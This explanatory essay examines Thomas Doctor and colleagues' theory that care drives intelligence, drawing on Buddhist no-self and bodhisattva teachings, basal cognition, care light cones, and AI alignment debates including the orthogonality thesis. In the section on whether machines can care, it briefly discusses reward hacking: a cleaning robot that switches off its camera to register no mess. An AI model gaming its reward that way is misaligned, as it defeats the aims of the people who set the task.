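# Thomas Doctor on care as the driver of intelligence in Buddhism and AI

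## Thomas Doctor and the ideas he brings together

Thomas H. Doctor is a scholar of Buddhist philosophy and a translator of Tibetan texts who works in Kathmandu. With four co-authors from computing, biology and the study of the mind, he has argued that what an agent can care about determines how intelligent it can be. They think people who build artificial intelligence could therefore learn from the bodhisattva. In Mahāyāna ("Great Vehicle") Buddhism, the branch that prevails in Tibet and East Asia, a bodhisattva vows to reach awakening for the sake of all sentient beings. The argument combines an ancient Buddhist account of selves and suffering with a young field of biology that looks for problem-solving in cells and tissues.

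Doctor is a professor and the principal at Kathmandu University's Centre for Buddhist Studies. The Centre belongs to Rangjung Yeshe Institute and is in a large working monastery, according to 84000's profile *Thomas H. Doctor*. 84000 is a project to translate the Tibetan Buddhist canon into English. Doctor has translated for it since it began and is now also its AI strategic consultant. In that role, his job is to bring ideas from the canon into discussions of AI safety and ethics. He earned his first degrees in Tibetan studies at Copenhagen and his doctorate at Lausanne, and has studied philosophy at Ka-Nying Shedrub Ling Monastery since the late 1980s, according to Rangjung Yeshe Institute's *Panelists for the 12th International Symposium*.

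His earlier scholarship concerns the Middle Way, or Madhyamaka, a school of Buddhist philosophy that goes back to the Indian thinker Nāgārjuna and denies that anything exists by its own nature. In *Reason and Experience in Tibetan Buddhism* (2014), Doctor used newly discovered texts to reconstruct the thought of Mabja Jangchub Tsöndrü, a Tibetan master who died in 1185. Shambhala, which published Doctor's translation of Mabja's commentary on Nāgārjuna, describes Mabja on its author page as among the first Tibetans to rely on the Indian philosopher Candrakīrti. Doctor's writing on AI draws on the Middle Way's arguments about selves and identity.

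Doctor turned to machines in 2020 with *True Love for the Artificial?*, in which he asked what attitude people should take towards virtual beings, given that Buddhists have never required a real subject behind the appearance of a mind. That year he also began directing a project at the Center for the Study of Apparent Selves, a research group hosted by Rangjung Yeshe Institute. According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Where Selves Are Mere Appearance*, the Center's first grant was worth $233,496 and ran from March 2020 to August 2022. It paid for work on a handbook that would pair Buddhist concepts with practical problems in AI, such as moral decisions and unexpected consequences. The team planned to try out the resulting model in workshops and publications.

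Rangjung Yeshe Institute's *New partnership with the Center for the Study of Apparent Selves* lists four people on the original team. Doctor was the director. Bill Duane, a former Google engineering executive who had become the company's "Superintendent of Well-Being", led strategy. The lead scientists were Elizaveta Solomonova, who studies dreams and consciousness at McGill University, and Olaf Witkowski, who researches AI and artificial life at Cross Labs in Kyoto. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, joined as lead for developmental biology and regenerative medicine. Other members have included Iman Gurung, a medical researcher, and Paul Colognese, a mathematician who works on AI alignment.

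Doctor, Witkowski, Solomonova, Duane and Levin first proposed that care drives intelligence in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, published in the journal *Entropy* in May 2022. In 2023 the Center's team published *Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology* in *BioSystems*. That paper recast the theory as a feedback loop of stress, care and intelligence, called the SCI loop. An autopoietic system is one that continually produces itself, as a living cell does. Doctor then wrote an essay under his own name, *Building Bodhisattvas*, for Buddhistdoor Global ahead of a conference in Taipei in June 2024, in which he offered the bodhisattva as a model for advanced AI.

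The 2022 paper uses ordinary words in special senses, and a reader who takes "stress" to mean pressure at work, or "care" to mean warm feeling, will misread much of what follows. Doctor and colleagues did not want to translate Buddhism into biology or biology into Buddhism, so they let the meanings of terms such as "stress", "care" and "self" emerge from bringing the two together, and supplied a glossary. They describe their concern as pragmatic first and philosophical second.

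### Stress, selves and emptiness

Most translators render the Sanskrit word *duḥkha* as "suffering", but it covers more than pain. Buddhist accounts describe the ordinary world as one of restless craving, in which beings are never finally satisfied and so are always driven to do more. Doctor and colleagues prefer to translate *duḥkha* as "stress", by which they mean the gap between how things are for an agent and how they should be by its own standard. This translation emphasizes one side of the traditional idea, that *duḥkha* drives beings to keep acting.

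No-self is the teaching that no single, lasting, controlling self can be found. It does not deny that people exist, or that they have experiences and plans. In *What Buddhism Can Teach Us About Artificial Intelligence*, Doctor and Linkenhoker (2023) describe a world in which there are no selves and yet selves appear, which explains the Center's name. A traditional illustration is the chariot of the monk Nāgasena. The chariot is not its wheels, its axle or its frame, nor is it something besides these, but "chariot" is still a good name for the parts in working order. The same is true of a person. The teaching has practical importance for Buddhists because they regard the mistaken sense of being a single, enduring individual as the root of many troubles.

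People who try to deny the self can easily deny something else instead. Candrakīrti illustrated this with a story, retold by the Barre Center for Buddhist Studies in *Losing Yourself* (2024). A man fears that a poisonous snake has settled in the wall of his house. He searches the house for an elephant, finds none, and relaxes. The snake stands for the self, and the elephant for whatever more convenient idea a person refutes in its place. Someone who gives up belief in an immortal soul, for instance, but still feels like the one in charge behind the eyes, has refuted only the more convenient idea.

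Doctor and colleagues also argue against the idea of the self as a controller. To fully control which thought came next, a person would have to know the thought before she had it, in which case she would already have thought it. Otherwise, an earlier act of control would have to select the thought, a still earlier act would have to select that act, and so on without end. They conclude that control over single thoughts is incoherent, though they allow for control over long stretches of time, since a person can take up practices that change which kinds of thoughts tend to arise. This seems right, but it leaves room for a weaker sort of control, such as noticing a thought and declining to follow it, which may be all that most people mean when they say they control their minds.

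Some Buddhists reject the flat statement that there is no self. An essayist in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, who gives priority to the early scriptures of the Pali canon, points out that the Buddha does not say this there, and that he called the doctrine a "thicket of views" that distracts from practice. On this reading, the Buddha advises people to stop identifying with any part of their experience, and the question of whether a self exists can stay open. Doctor works from later Indian and Tibetan philosophers, who argue at length that analysis finds no such self.

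Emptiness (*śūnyatā*) extends the point from persons to everything. In his Buddhistdoor Global essay, Doctor explains it as the understanding that everything depends on other things and so has no identity of its own. A potter, for example, is a potter only because she makes pots, the making requires her and the clay, and the clay becomes a pot only through the making. Agent, action and object are neither three separate things nor a single thing. Doctor and colleagues follow the tradition in applying this analysis to the understanding of emptiness too, so that the one who recognises emptiness and the recognition are also empty. The tradition compares empty things to dreams and mirages. A mirage does appear, and a thirsty traveller can act on it, although there is no water.

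### From no-self to care for others

A bodhisattva accepts responsibility for the flourishing of all sentient beings, everywhere and at all times. Doctor and colleagues quote the vow as "for the sake of all sentient life, I shall achieve awakening". Another form, paraphrased in a Buddhistdoor Global essay on the temple robot Mindar, has four vows: to practise compassion, to dispel delusion, to open the gates of the Dharma (the Buddha's teaching) and to embody its way. Awakening here includes omniscience, direct knowledge of all things at once, both as they are and as they seem to the beings who perceive them. The bodhisattva wants this knowledge in order to help. The tradition treats care and insight, the bodhisattva's two drives, as inseparable.

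Mahāyāna authors expect the discovery that there is no self to make people more caring rather than indifferent, and Doctor and colleagues explain why. An ordinary person feels that she is the subject of her experiences and the author of her actions. With this feeling comes, without any argument, the sense that she deserves to do well, so she gives her own troubles special and constant attention. Insight into no-self removes the reason for this special treatment, since the self that seemed to merit it does not exist in the way she supposed. Afterwards she sees the everyday world again, with its many apparent selves, including her own. She now senses that every one of them deserves to do well, as forcefully and naturally as she once felt it about herself alone.

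If no self has special standing, then one's own self has none, and every apparent self has an equal claim to care. But that claim could be zero, since a person who cared about nobody would also treat everyone alike. Doctor and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, and count "the feasibility of genuine care in a world without real individuals" among the perennial issues of Buddhist philosophy. They answer that agents already act for beneficiaries who are not fixed selves. Someone who saves for old age is looking after a future person who, on the Buddhist view, is no more a fixed self than a stranger is, and the abilities that let her do this can serve strangers as well.

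That reply shows that an apparent self can be an object of care, but not that everyone who sees through the self will begin to care. Someone might instead conclude that saving for old age was a mistake. The traditional path seems to allow for this, because a new bodhisattva first makes the commitment to all beings, out of loving care, and then gradually cultivates the insight. Doctor was cautious on this point in 2020, reporting the Buddhist claim that the illusion-like nature of things entails universal care and suggesting that people might test such claims for their practical relevance.

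### Cells that solve problems

The biological half of the theory begins with homeostasis, the process by which a living thing keeps some variable near a set point. The human body, for example, senses its temperature and shivers if it is too low or sweats if it is too high, until the temperature is closer to the set point. Doctor and colleagues treat this loop of measuring, comparing and acting as the central activity of life, which organisms must keep up because their surroundings constantly push them away from their set points. They call the difference between the current state and the set point stress, and they see it as the link between biology and duḥkha.

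Duḥkha resembles stress in that craving and homeostasis both keep a creature working to close a gap that never stays closed for long. The comparison is more doubtful when it comes to feeling. Sentient beings undergo duḥkha, but few people would say that a thermostat suffers when its reading differs from its set point. The definition of stress does not settle whether a system under stress feels anything.

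Basal cognition is the study of how organisms track their surroundings and act to stay alive without needing a nervous system, as their ancestors did long before nervous systems evolved. *Counting with Cilia* quotes a similar definition. The field's subjects include slime moulds, plants and bacteria. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on one slime mould, sets out the field's basic argument that organisms without brains face much the same challenges as animals and would gain just as much from detecting, storing and learning from information. It would therefore be odd to reserve the word "cognition" for the recent minority with neurons. In *Bioelectric networks*, Levin (2023) describes the field as trying to understand how minds scale up, from competent cells to beings with goals that belong to the whole rather than its parts.

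Levin's favoured example is the growing body. Cells in an embryo or in regenerating tissue work together towards a particular anatomy, which Doctor and colleagues regard as problem-solving in a space of possible shapes. In their account, cells come to share such a goal by connecting through gap junctions, small channels that let molecules pass directly from the inside of one cell to the inside of the next. When an injury sets off a spike of calcium in one cell and the spike spreads, the neighbouring cells cannot tell that the signal started elsewhere, so the information about the injury now belongs to the group. Each cell still looks after itself, but the "self" it looks after has grown, and the group can pursue an aim that no single cell could represent, such as the right number of fingers. Doctor and colleagues understand cancer as a reversal of this process, in which cells that lose these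 connections may go back to acting like single-celled organisms and treat the rest of the body as mere environment.

Researchers still dispute whether any of this counts as cognition. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* notes that many still assume cognition involves internal representations and depends on a nervous system. Philosophers have proposed various criteria for where cognition begins, and *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* describes how the choice of criterion determines which organisms qualify. The description of cells as having goals and selves depends at least partly on how this dispute is resolved, though the facts about gap junctions do not. Doctor's group needs that description to place everything from bacteria to bodhisattvas on a single scale.

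The scale comes from Levin's (2019) *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, which defined an individual by its ability to pursue goals at a certain level of scale and organisation, and proposed a way to compare individuals on that basis. This led to the cognitive light cone, the limits in space and time of the largest goals an agent can pursue. Both sides of the collaboration could already agree that a self is a process whose boundaries can change. The Buddhist side adds an agent that changes them on purpose. Evolution has produced creatures with larger and larger goals, but someone who takes the bodhisattva vow makes expanding her concern a goal in itself and sets no limit on whose stress it may include. Doctor and colleagues claim that this expands intelligence as well.

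They address that claim partly to people who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the right aims. In his Buddhistdoor Global essay, Doctor gives the usual formulation, in which the right aims are those that accord with human values. Doctor objects that this assumes a coherent set of human values, when even a single person has trouble stating what she consistently wants.

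## How the theory defines intelligence through stress and care

Doctor and colleagues define stress as the gap between an agent's current state and its optimal state, care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the degree of an agent's capacity to identify stress and seek its relief. They leave brains and feelings out of these definitions so that the terms fit a microbe, a person and a computer program equally well.

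A bacterium has stress, care and intelligence as the theory defines them. If it needs more sugar than the surrounding water holds, the shortfall is its stress. It cares because it spends energy on closing that gap by swimming towards sweeter water, and its skill at finding the sugar is its intelligence. The bacterium does nothing for anyone else, so care in this sense is not yet kindness, and a ruthless person may have plenty of it. Care becomes kindness only with compassion, when it is directed at the stress of others. The claim that care drives intelligence is easy to accept for the bacterium, because there it means only that a creature with no goals would have no problems to solve.

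*Self-Concern Across Scales* describes nearly the same thing, which it calls "self-concern". A system has self-concern if, when disturbed, it tends to return to states in which it can keep itself going. To do this, it must track its own physical states and compare them with optimal ones that it somehow encodes. It needs no beliefs, desires or self-awareness. Self-concern can even diverge from what a person wants. In an ageing body, some systems slowly stop returning to a healthy state even though the person wants to live as much as ever.

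The definition of stress is incomplete because an agent can close the gap between its state and its standard either by changing the state or by lowering the standard, as when a student who has failed an exam decides that the exam never mattered. If both counted as relief, giving up would be an easy form of intelligence. Doctor and colleagues accept that targets move, but they clearly do not want agents to lower them. They briefly consider dissolving one's goals and object that this would also dissolve the self. They prefer to enlarge goals, and they use the cognitive light cone to represent a goal's size.

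### What an agent cares about and what it can reach

In the theory of relativity, the light cone of an event contains everything that a signal from the event could reach, and everything from which a signal could have reached it. Doctor and colleagues apply this idea to goals. Their diagram plots space against time, with the agent's here and now at the centre and a boundary around the largest goals the agent can pursue. A bacterium manages the local sugar concentration with a little memory and foresight, so its cone is tiny. A dog has a wider area of concern, but it probably cannot care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months. Humans can work towards planet-wide goals that will be reached only after their deaths. Seeing a distant galaxy does not enlarge a person's cone unless she wants something to happen there, because the boundary depends on goals rather than perception.

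Doctor and his coauthors then distinguish two cones. The care light cone is the set of states an agent cares about, and the physical light cone is the set of states it can reach from where it is. They illustrate the difference with chess. In a ladder mate, two heavy pieces, such as two rooks or a rook and a queen, take turns driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. A player who has lost her rooks and queen, and has no pawn left to promote, may still be hoping for a ladder mate. The position she wants is inside her care cone but outside her physical cone. Conversely, a win twenty moves away is physically reachable but lies outside the care cone of a player who cannot calculate that far.

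That distant win shows that the care cone mixes what a player wants with what she can foresee. She wants to win but lacks foresight. If a lack of foresight counts as a limit on care, then care already includes a cognitive ability, and the link between care and intelligence is partly true by definition. The same problem affects the paper's perfect player, who sees every possibility and whose care cone therefore covers every possible board. She cares about the boards on which she has lost only in the sense that she takes them into account. Doctor and his coauthors also write that goals cease to exist when the care cone covers the whole space of possible states, which is hard to reconcile with the unlimited cone they give the bodhisattva.

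### How a self comes to include its neighbours

The theory's model for widening care is the gap junction, through which a cell mistakes its neighbour's injury for its own. In the more familiar form of cell communication, one cell releases a molecule and a receptor on another cell detects it. This signal arrives from outside, so the receiving cell does not mistake it for a trace of its own past.

According to Doctor and colleagues, cells that share their insides in this way cooperate because they cannot hide information from each other, and because a cell that harms its neighbour is itself affected within seconds. As the self grows, so do its goals. A single cell works towards becoming two cells, while a joined group works towards building an organ.

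From this, Doctor and his colleagues argue more generally that an agent that already manages its own stress has most of what it needs to manage someone else's. Because a homeostatic loop is made of separable parts, they say, the agent only has to turn outwards the sensors that normally face inwards. This seems too quick, because compassion also requires the agent to treat the other's stress as something to reduce. A wolf that picks out the limping deer in a herd has read the deer's stress accurately, but it uses the information to kill the deer. Gap junctions make cells respond to a neighbour's stress as their own, because a cell cannot separate its neighbour's signal from its own. People rarely confuse their own pain with someone else's, so something else has to make them treat another person's stress as something to reduce.

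An example invented for this report shows how an agent's choice can depend on the weight it gives to another's stress. Agents A and B both have a set point of 10. A is at 6, so its stress is 4, and B is at 3, so its stress is 7. A can act once, either cutting its own stress by 2 or cutting B's by 5. Suppose A minimises its own stress plus *w* times B's stress, where *w* is the weight A gives to B.

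| A's action | A's stress afterwards | B's stress afterwards | What A minimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps itself | 2 | 7 | 2 + 7*w* |
| Helps B | 4 | 2 | 4 + 2*w* |

A helps B when 4 + 2*w* is less than 2 + 7*w*, that is, when *w* is greater than 0.4. When *w* is zero, A ignores B no matter how well it can read B's state. Cells joined by gap junctions behave roughly as if *w* were 1.

Raising *w* makes the pair better off, since A now removes five units of stress rather than two. But it changes only which action A chooses, because A has the same two actions, with the same effects, at every value of *w*. A does need some way to detect B's stress, and gaining one would let it identify more, but that improvement would come from the sensor, not from *w*. For care to make A more intelligent, it would have to lead A to acquire new abilities over time.

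In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) suggest that in creatures that can tell themselves apart, the weight grows out of self-interest under uncertainty. An agent with a body is part of the world it acts on, and it does not fully control even itself. It therefore has no sharp line between self and surroundings, and its model of itself can extend to whatever it can reliably predict and coordinate with, including other agents. Protecting a reliable partner then protects its own future options. They connect this with how quickly social animals identify with others that mimic them or move in time with them. In the example, *w* would depend on how dependable and useful B was to A. This explains care between partners well, but is much less able to explain care for a stranger who can never return it.

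### The stress-care-intelligence loop

*Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology*, whose first author was Witkowski, arranged stress, care and intelligence in a circle called the SCI loop. In his Buddhistdoor Global essay, Doctor explains that a system perceives a mismatch between how things appear and how they should be, care moves it to resolve the mismatch, and the effort engages its intelligence. He says that its intelligence then grows if the system generally seeks out stress, stays the same if it merely maintains the status quo, and shrinks if it avoids stress.

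A gardener might check under leaves for pests before they do any damage, and so learn about insects, soil and weather. Another waters the plants when they wilt and learns little more each year. A third finds the dying plants upsetting, stops going outside, and gradually forgets what he knew. Described this way, the loop is a plausible account of how practice builds skill, and it includes change over time, which the example of A and B lacked.

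According to *Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology*, SCI loops are individuals only because of their dynamics, so they can merge. Doctor adds that they can also split. Loops merge when stress passes between them, through a mechanism Doctor and colleagues had already described. One system signals its stress, and a second system responds in a way that lowers it. A hungry baby, for example, signals stress by crying. The two systems need a shared protocol, so crying helps the baby only if someone understands what it means. People and computers also exchange stress when a user's instruction sets a program to work and the program's error message sends the user back to correct the instruction. The 2023 paper infers that technology is better seen as a partner than as a mere tool.

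Doctor weakens the model by writing that ignoring stress is itself a form of caring about it. If so, the gardener who stays indoors also cares, and no behaviour would count as a lack of care. The claim that care drives intelligence could then never turn out false. To be testable, it would have to specify which kind of care, or how much of it, makes a loop grow. The model also needs a limit, because people who seek out more trouble than they can handle often collapse instead of growing. The 2022 paper acknowledges that the cycle of larger concerns and harder problems may break down, but doesn't specify when.

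### How far the mathematics goes

Doctor and colleagues fairly describe their treatment of AI as "approaching" a mathematical representation. They offer two analogies from machine learning. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples with known answers, and a loss function measures how far its outputs are from those answers. Training adjusts the program to reduce the loss, much as an organism acts to reduce its stress. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and Doctor and colleagues equate negative reward with stress.

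Loss is the closer match to stress because it measures distance from a target. However, the designers choose that target, whereas stress is supposed to be a gap by the agent's own standard. Most programs also stop calculating their loss after training, so on this analogy a finished image classifier would have no stress. Negative reward fits less well. In a task that never ends, with future rewards discounted at a fixed rate, a programmer can add the same number to every reward until none is negative without changing the best way to behave, so the minus sign cannot be what drives the agent. A better counterpart to stress would be the difference between the reward an agent is getting and the most it could get.

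"Biology, Buddhism, and AI: Care as the Driver of Intelligence" illustrates light cones with drawings but gives no way to measure their size. The paper calls the usual spinning-top shape a simplification and sketches three less regular ones: a "futurist" who cares mainly about complex future scenarios, a "historian" absorbed in the past, and a "chauvinist" who settles most questions about the future with a one-sided story about a remote past. It adds that a care cone may be a scatter of disconnected clouds in which some states matter more than others. It is hard to say which of two such clouds is bigger. An astronomer who wants a colleague to photograph one particular comet in 200 years has a goal that reaches far in space and time but concerns a single object. A nurse with thirty patients has a cone that extends no further than the hospital but is full of detail. Without a rule for weighing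 reach against detail, we can clearly say that one agent's cone is larger than another's only in extreme cases, such as a human and a bacterium.

The cone also doesn't capture everything that Doctor and his coauthors mean by intelligence. They suggest, as a rule of thumb, that an intelligent system finds a simpler or more efficient solution than an unintelligent one. As an example, they compare two programs that estimate π. One scatters random points over a square and counts how many fall inside a circle, while the other uses fast multiplication of very large numbers. Both have the same goal, and so presumably the same cone, but one may need far less computing than the other. Doctor and his coauthors concede that ranking agents may be extremely difficult because they differ so much from one environment to the next.

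### Whether a machine can have stress and care

The 2023 paper applies its model to all intelligent agents "regardless of their substrates" (what they are made of). This follows if stress is a gap between a current and an optimal state, and care is whatever works to close it. By these definitions, a machine that measures its own battery and drives to a charger has both stress and care. However, artificial systems often depend on people to keep them running, and in such cases Doctor and colleagues suggest treating the machine and its maintainer as one system. The stress may then lie mostly with the maintainer.

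Kiefer (2025) raises a more serious challenge in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, arguing that today's digital systems cannot truly care because they generate no motivation of their own. On his account, random fluctuations at small scales in a living body help produce the behavior of the whole organism, whereas a digital computer's circuits filter such fluctuations out so that every component reads as a clean 0 or 1. The program therefore has no essential connection with the physical activity underneath. Kiefer compares it to a sign made of flaming letters, where the message lies in the shape and anything that glowed would work as well as fire.

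Knowledge can survive this separation, since any mark can store information for someone who has the key, but Kiefer thinks desire cannot, because desiring something means producing action from within. In a digital agent, the number labelled "cost" has no value in itself for the agent, and affects behaviour only because programmers have built machinery that responds to it. If he is right, a loss function resembles stress only in form. Giving the program homeostatic set points copied from biology would not help, because the code enforcing them would still be imposed from outside.

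Kiefer finds support in reward hacking, where a program maximises its reward in a way its designers did not intend. A cleaning robot that earns its reward when its camera registers no mess might switch the camera off. People do something similar with addictive drugs, but they can also reject the drug and try to change what they want. Kiefer argues that a digital agent could never have a motive to rewrite the rules that govern it, since its only motives come from those rules. The robot example does not quite prove his point, because it shows that the designers gave the robot the wrong goal, not that the robot has no goal. By the definitions of Doctor and colleagues, switching off the camera is an efficient way for the robot to relieve its stress.

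Although Kiefer says a lot about life, his standard does not require biological tissue. It requires that the physical behaviour of the hardware directly carry out the thinking, and computers that exploited their own electrical noise might qualify. But it remains unclear why noise in the hardware should make anything matter to a system. His account also implies that plankton are "deeply aligned" with human beings. He accepts this and takes it as a sign that agreement on particular values requires more than a shared kind of motivation.

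Others say that organisms differ from machines because organisms maintain themselves. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replies with a design for a robot. It runs on solar power and moves towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its parts together, so it falls apart without power. It orders replacements for broken parts, checks each delivery and rejects fakes. If one of its three processors fails, it ejects that processor and runs on the other two. A plastic shell separates it from its surroundings, and it repairs any cracks. Schwitzgebel sees no obstacle in principle to building it with standard tools, and concludes that autopoiesis depends on how a system functions, not on what it is made of.

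Schwitzgebel is arguing about consciousness, against the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who doubts that AI systems can be conscious partly because they do not produce and maintain themselves. Still, the robot helps separate two objections that are easy to confuse. It would be a counterexample to the claim that a machine cannot look after itself, and it plainly has stress and care as the 2022 paper defines them. But it would not meet Kiefer's objection if ordinary digital processors controlled it, because its repairs would still follow from code that shuts out the activity of the hardware.

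Christov-Moore and colleagues, who include Kiefer, take a position in between. They agree that care depends on being vulnerable and mortal, but they think programmers can begin to study both conditions in reinforcement-learning agents. An agent is vulnerable if events in its world can damage its sensors, its limbs or its way of choosing actions. It is mortal if it can enter a state from which no action leads out and no programmer resets it. Such an agent would have reason to seek what researchers call empowerment, the degree to which its actions determine a wide variety of outcomes. Kiefer gives the formula as

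*I*(*S*; *A*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)

Here *H*(*S*) is the variety of states that may result, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains about them once the action is known. Empowerment is high when an agent can reliably bring about many different outcomes. It is zero for a dead agent, because every action leaves things as they are. The proposal is still an outline without experiments, but it turns an argument about the nature of life into something researchers could build and observe.

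Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions* insists that people should look for intelligence by experiment and not rule it out beforehand on philosophical grounds. This is good advice about abilities, because an experiment can show whether a system repairs itself or ever revises its own goals. Kiefer predicts that digital agents will have no motive to revise theirs. It is harder to imagine an experiment that would show whether a low battery is bad for the robot or is merely a number that its program responds to.

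The functional definitions do not depend on an answer to that, and engineers who only want to compare how systems pursue goals do not need one. But Doctor and colleagues also propose that people should judge what they owe to an unfamiliar being by how much care it can show for others. A robot could score well by tracking and working to reduce the stress of everyone around it. That would be a reason to value the robot, but people would owe it something for its own sake only if its own stress mattered to it.

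## Does wider care make a mind more intelligent?

The theory implies that a robot would become more intelligent if it came to care about more things, whether or not a low battery matters to it. Doctor and colleagues argue for this in four steps, by considering what happens to someone who takes the bodhisattva vow.

1. An agent's goals mark the bounds of its mind, and larger goals go with greater intelligence.
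2. A person who takes the vow takes on the needs of all sentient beings, everywhere and at all times.
3. Her care light cone therefore becomes unlimited, although her physical light cone stays that of a human being.
4. Care translates into intelligence, so the way to unlimited intelligence is now open to her.

Doctor and colleagues contrast the new bodhisattva with a person who already thinks on a huge scale, and has explored distant galaxies with a view to space travel many generations from now. That person's concern is vast but finite. The new bodhisattva intends to help beings wherever they are, and her concern also extends to the past, because helping people skilfully may require knowing what happened before. Doctor and colleagues draw her as an ordinary cone of reachable states inside a boundless sphere of care. They use the picture to explain why Buddhist tradition calls the first vow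 "the root of omniscience", even though it seems to be a promise about goodness rather than intelligence.

*Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which applies Buddhist ideas to alignment, uses the same argument to reach the stronger conclusion that "scaling intelligence and scaling compassion become synonymous".

### What a promise changes

The argument conflates what an agent can pursue with what it has promised to pursue. Step 1 relies on a measure of the largest goals an agent can pursue, and the paper elsewhere describes practical concern as being "willing and able to spend energy" on monitoring and controlling something. The vow makes a person willing to do this without making her able to. A ten-year-old who vows to cure every disease has a larger aim than a biochemist who has spent her career on one protein, but knows far less about curing disease.

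Doctor and colleagues partly concede this. They write that a person who takes the vow is unlikely to notice her mental boundaries vanish during the ceremony, and that her mind will in many ways go on as before. In that case, her scope of concern has gone from finite to infinite without any change in her skill.

They can reply that the vow begins a process that takes years. The paper describes the vow as starting a positive feedback loop, and in his Buddhistdoor Global essay Doctor describes a bodhisattva who keeps looking for new sources of stress to notice, understand and address. Such a person always has a motive to learn. A mother whose child has a rare disease may teach herself more genetics in a year than she learned at school, because she cares about the child.

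This is the most persuasive form of the theory, but it makes care only one ingredient of intelligence. Another mother may love her child just as much but lack the time or schooling to follow the research. The first mother also learned so much because she cared intensely about one child, whereas the vow extends care to all beings. A person who spreads her limited hours that widely might learn less about each of them.

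In a meditation experiment called the ReSource project, care and one skill that a bodhisattva needs improved most with different training. Participants took three-month courses in attention, compassion and perspective-taking. *Differential benefits of mental training types* explains that the two main groups took the compassion and perspective courses in opposite orders so that researchers could compare the effects within the same people. The compassion course did most for compassion, but the perspective course did most for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people are thinking. That summary comes from the protocol of a later study, *Investigating differential effects of socio-emotional and mindfulness-based online interventions on mental health*, which therefore predicted that new compassion training would leave theory of mind unchanged. People need theory of mind to recognize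 much of other people's stress, so caring more does not seem to be enough to make them better at recognizing it. But three months is a short time, and caring more might improve this skill over a lifetime.

On Doctor and colleagues' account, a bodhisattva with an unlimited cone should have no goals, yet they end by crediting her with "infinite goals and infinite care". Perhaps she can have both an unlimited cone and goals if having a goal means preferring some states to others. She would care about every state and still prefer those in which beings flourish. But then her goals come from how she ranks the states, and the size of the cone, which was meant to indicate her intelligence, explains very little about them.

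The paper also faces a mathematical difficulty because it describes care cones as probability distributions, whose weights must add up to 1. Infinitely many separate beings cannot all get the same weight, because the total would be infinite if that weight were positive and zero if it were zero. Doctor and colleagues could drop the word "probability" and let total care grow without limit, but they would still need to explain how an agent with finite time should divide its efforts.

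### Vows to know, to rule and to obstruct

Doctor and colleagues try to show that the bodhisattva's vow leads to greater intelligence than any other vow that ranges over all of space and time.

Doctor and colleagues expect less of an agent that vows only to know everything there is to know than of one driven by care. Care, they argue, drives an agent both to measure the world and to change it, whereas a pure wish for knowledge includes no drive to change anything and may lead to passivity. They suggest that care may be necessary for developments as radical as superintelligence. But people often have to change the world to learn about it, as physicists did when they built a 27-kilometre ring of magnets to look for new particles. By the paper's definitions, a curious agent also has care, since its ignorance is a form of stress.

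Doctor offers the basis for a better reply in his essay, where he writes that knowledge is empty unless it makes a concrete difference. This can be read as a point about priorities. Unlike an agent that wants to know everything, an agent that wants to help has an obvious reason to study malaria before counting grains of sand. This is an advantage, although a curious agent has priorities too, such as preferring laws that explain a lot to facts that explain little.

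A tyrant might instead vow to subjugate everyone in time and space for his own pleasure. Doctor and colleagues answer that personal needs are limited and predictable. People mostly want pleasure, wealth and health, so the tyrant's aim is trivial despite its scale, while the bodhisattva has to learn the endlessly varied needs of endlessly many beings. This is a fair description of the tyrant's aim, but it overlooks what he must do to achieve it. A simple aim can require complex planning, as it does in chess. To keep billions of people subdued, the tyrant has to predict who will rebel, whom they trust and what bribe they would take.

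The hardest case is Māra, sometimes called the Buddhist devil, who tried to distract the future Buddha on the eve of his awakening. Māra wants to prevent every being from awakening and wants nothing for himself, so his concern is as universal and directed at others as the bodhisattva's. Doctor and colleagues tentatively reply that Māra only wants things to stay as they are, which requires much less measuring and modifying than endless transformation.

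This reply fits badly with the rest of their theory, which traces all intelligence back to homeostasis, itself a way of keeping things as they are. Māra would also need to understand other minds to keep things as they are. To stop a particular person from awakening, he must know what might awaken her and what would tempt her away, and he must respond to whatever the bodhisattva tries next.

Doctor and colleagues could answer that obstruction is easier than help, because a being that needs many things to go right can be stopped by one thing going wrong. They also find Māra in impersonal forces such as entropy and inertia, which obstruct without understanding anyone. But this shows only that Māra's kind of malice is easy. Someone could instead vow to give every being, forever, whatever would distress it most by its own standard. That vow requires the same detailed knowledge of every mind as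 the bodhisattva's, and it has no end state either. If the bodhisattva's vow expands intelligence because it is about others and never ends, this one should expand it just as much.

A helper may learn more about others' stress than a tormentor, because beings have a reason to signal their stress to someone who will relieve it and to hide it from someone who will exploit it. But a tormentor who convincingly pretends to help would get the same information.

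Doctor and colleagues end their comparisons by warning that greater intelligence brings no lasting peace. A mind that can care about more will find more problems, and solving them prepares it to find still more. The bodhisattva accepts this in advance and must take the vow gladly, so that she can keep going without fear, hesitation or disappointment at never reaching a final success. This is sensible advice about perseverance, but it doesn't explain why anyone would take the vow, since an agent that wanted only to reduce its own stress would refuse a goal that gave it infinite stress.

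### The orthogonality thesis

The main rival view, the orthogonality thesis, predates the paper. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligent machine's only final goal might be to calculate the digits of π or to make as many paperclips as possible.

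Bostrom qualifies his claim by noting that a very simple system might lack the memory for complicated motives, and that an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also limits the claim to which minds are possible, leaving aside how easy they would be to build. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as idealised models and as physically possible machines.

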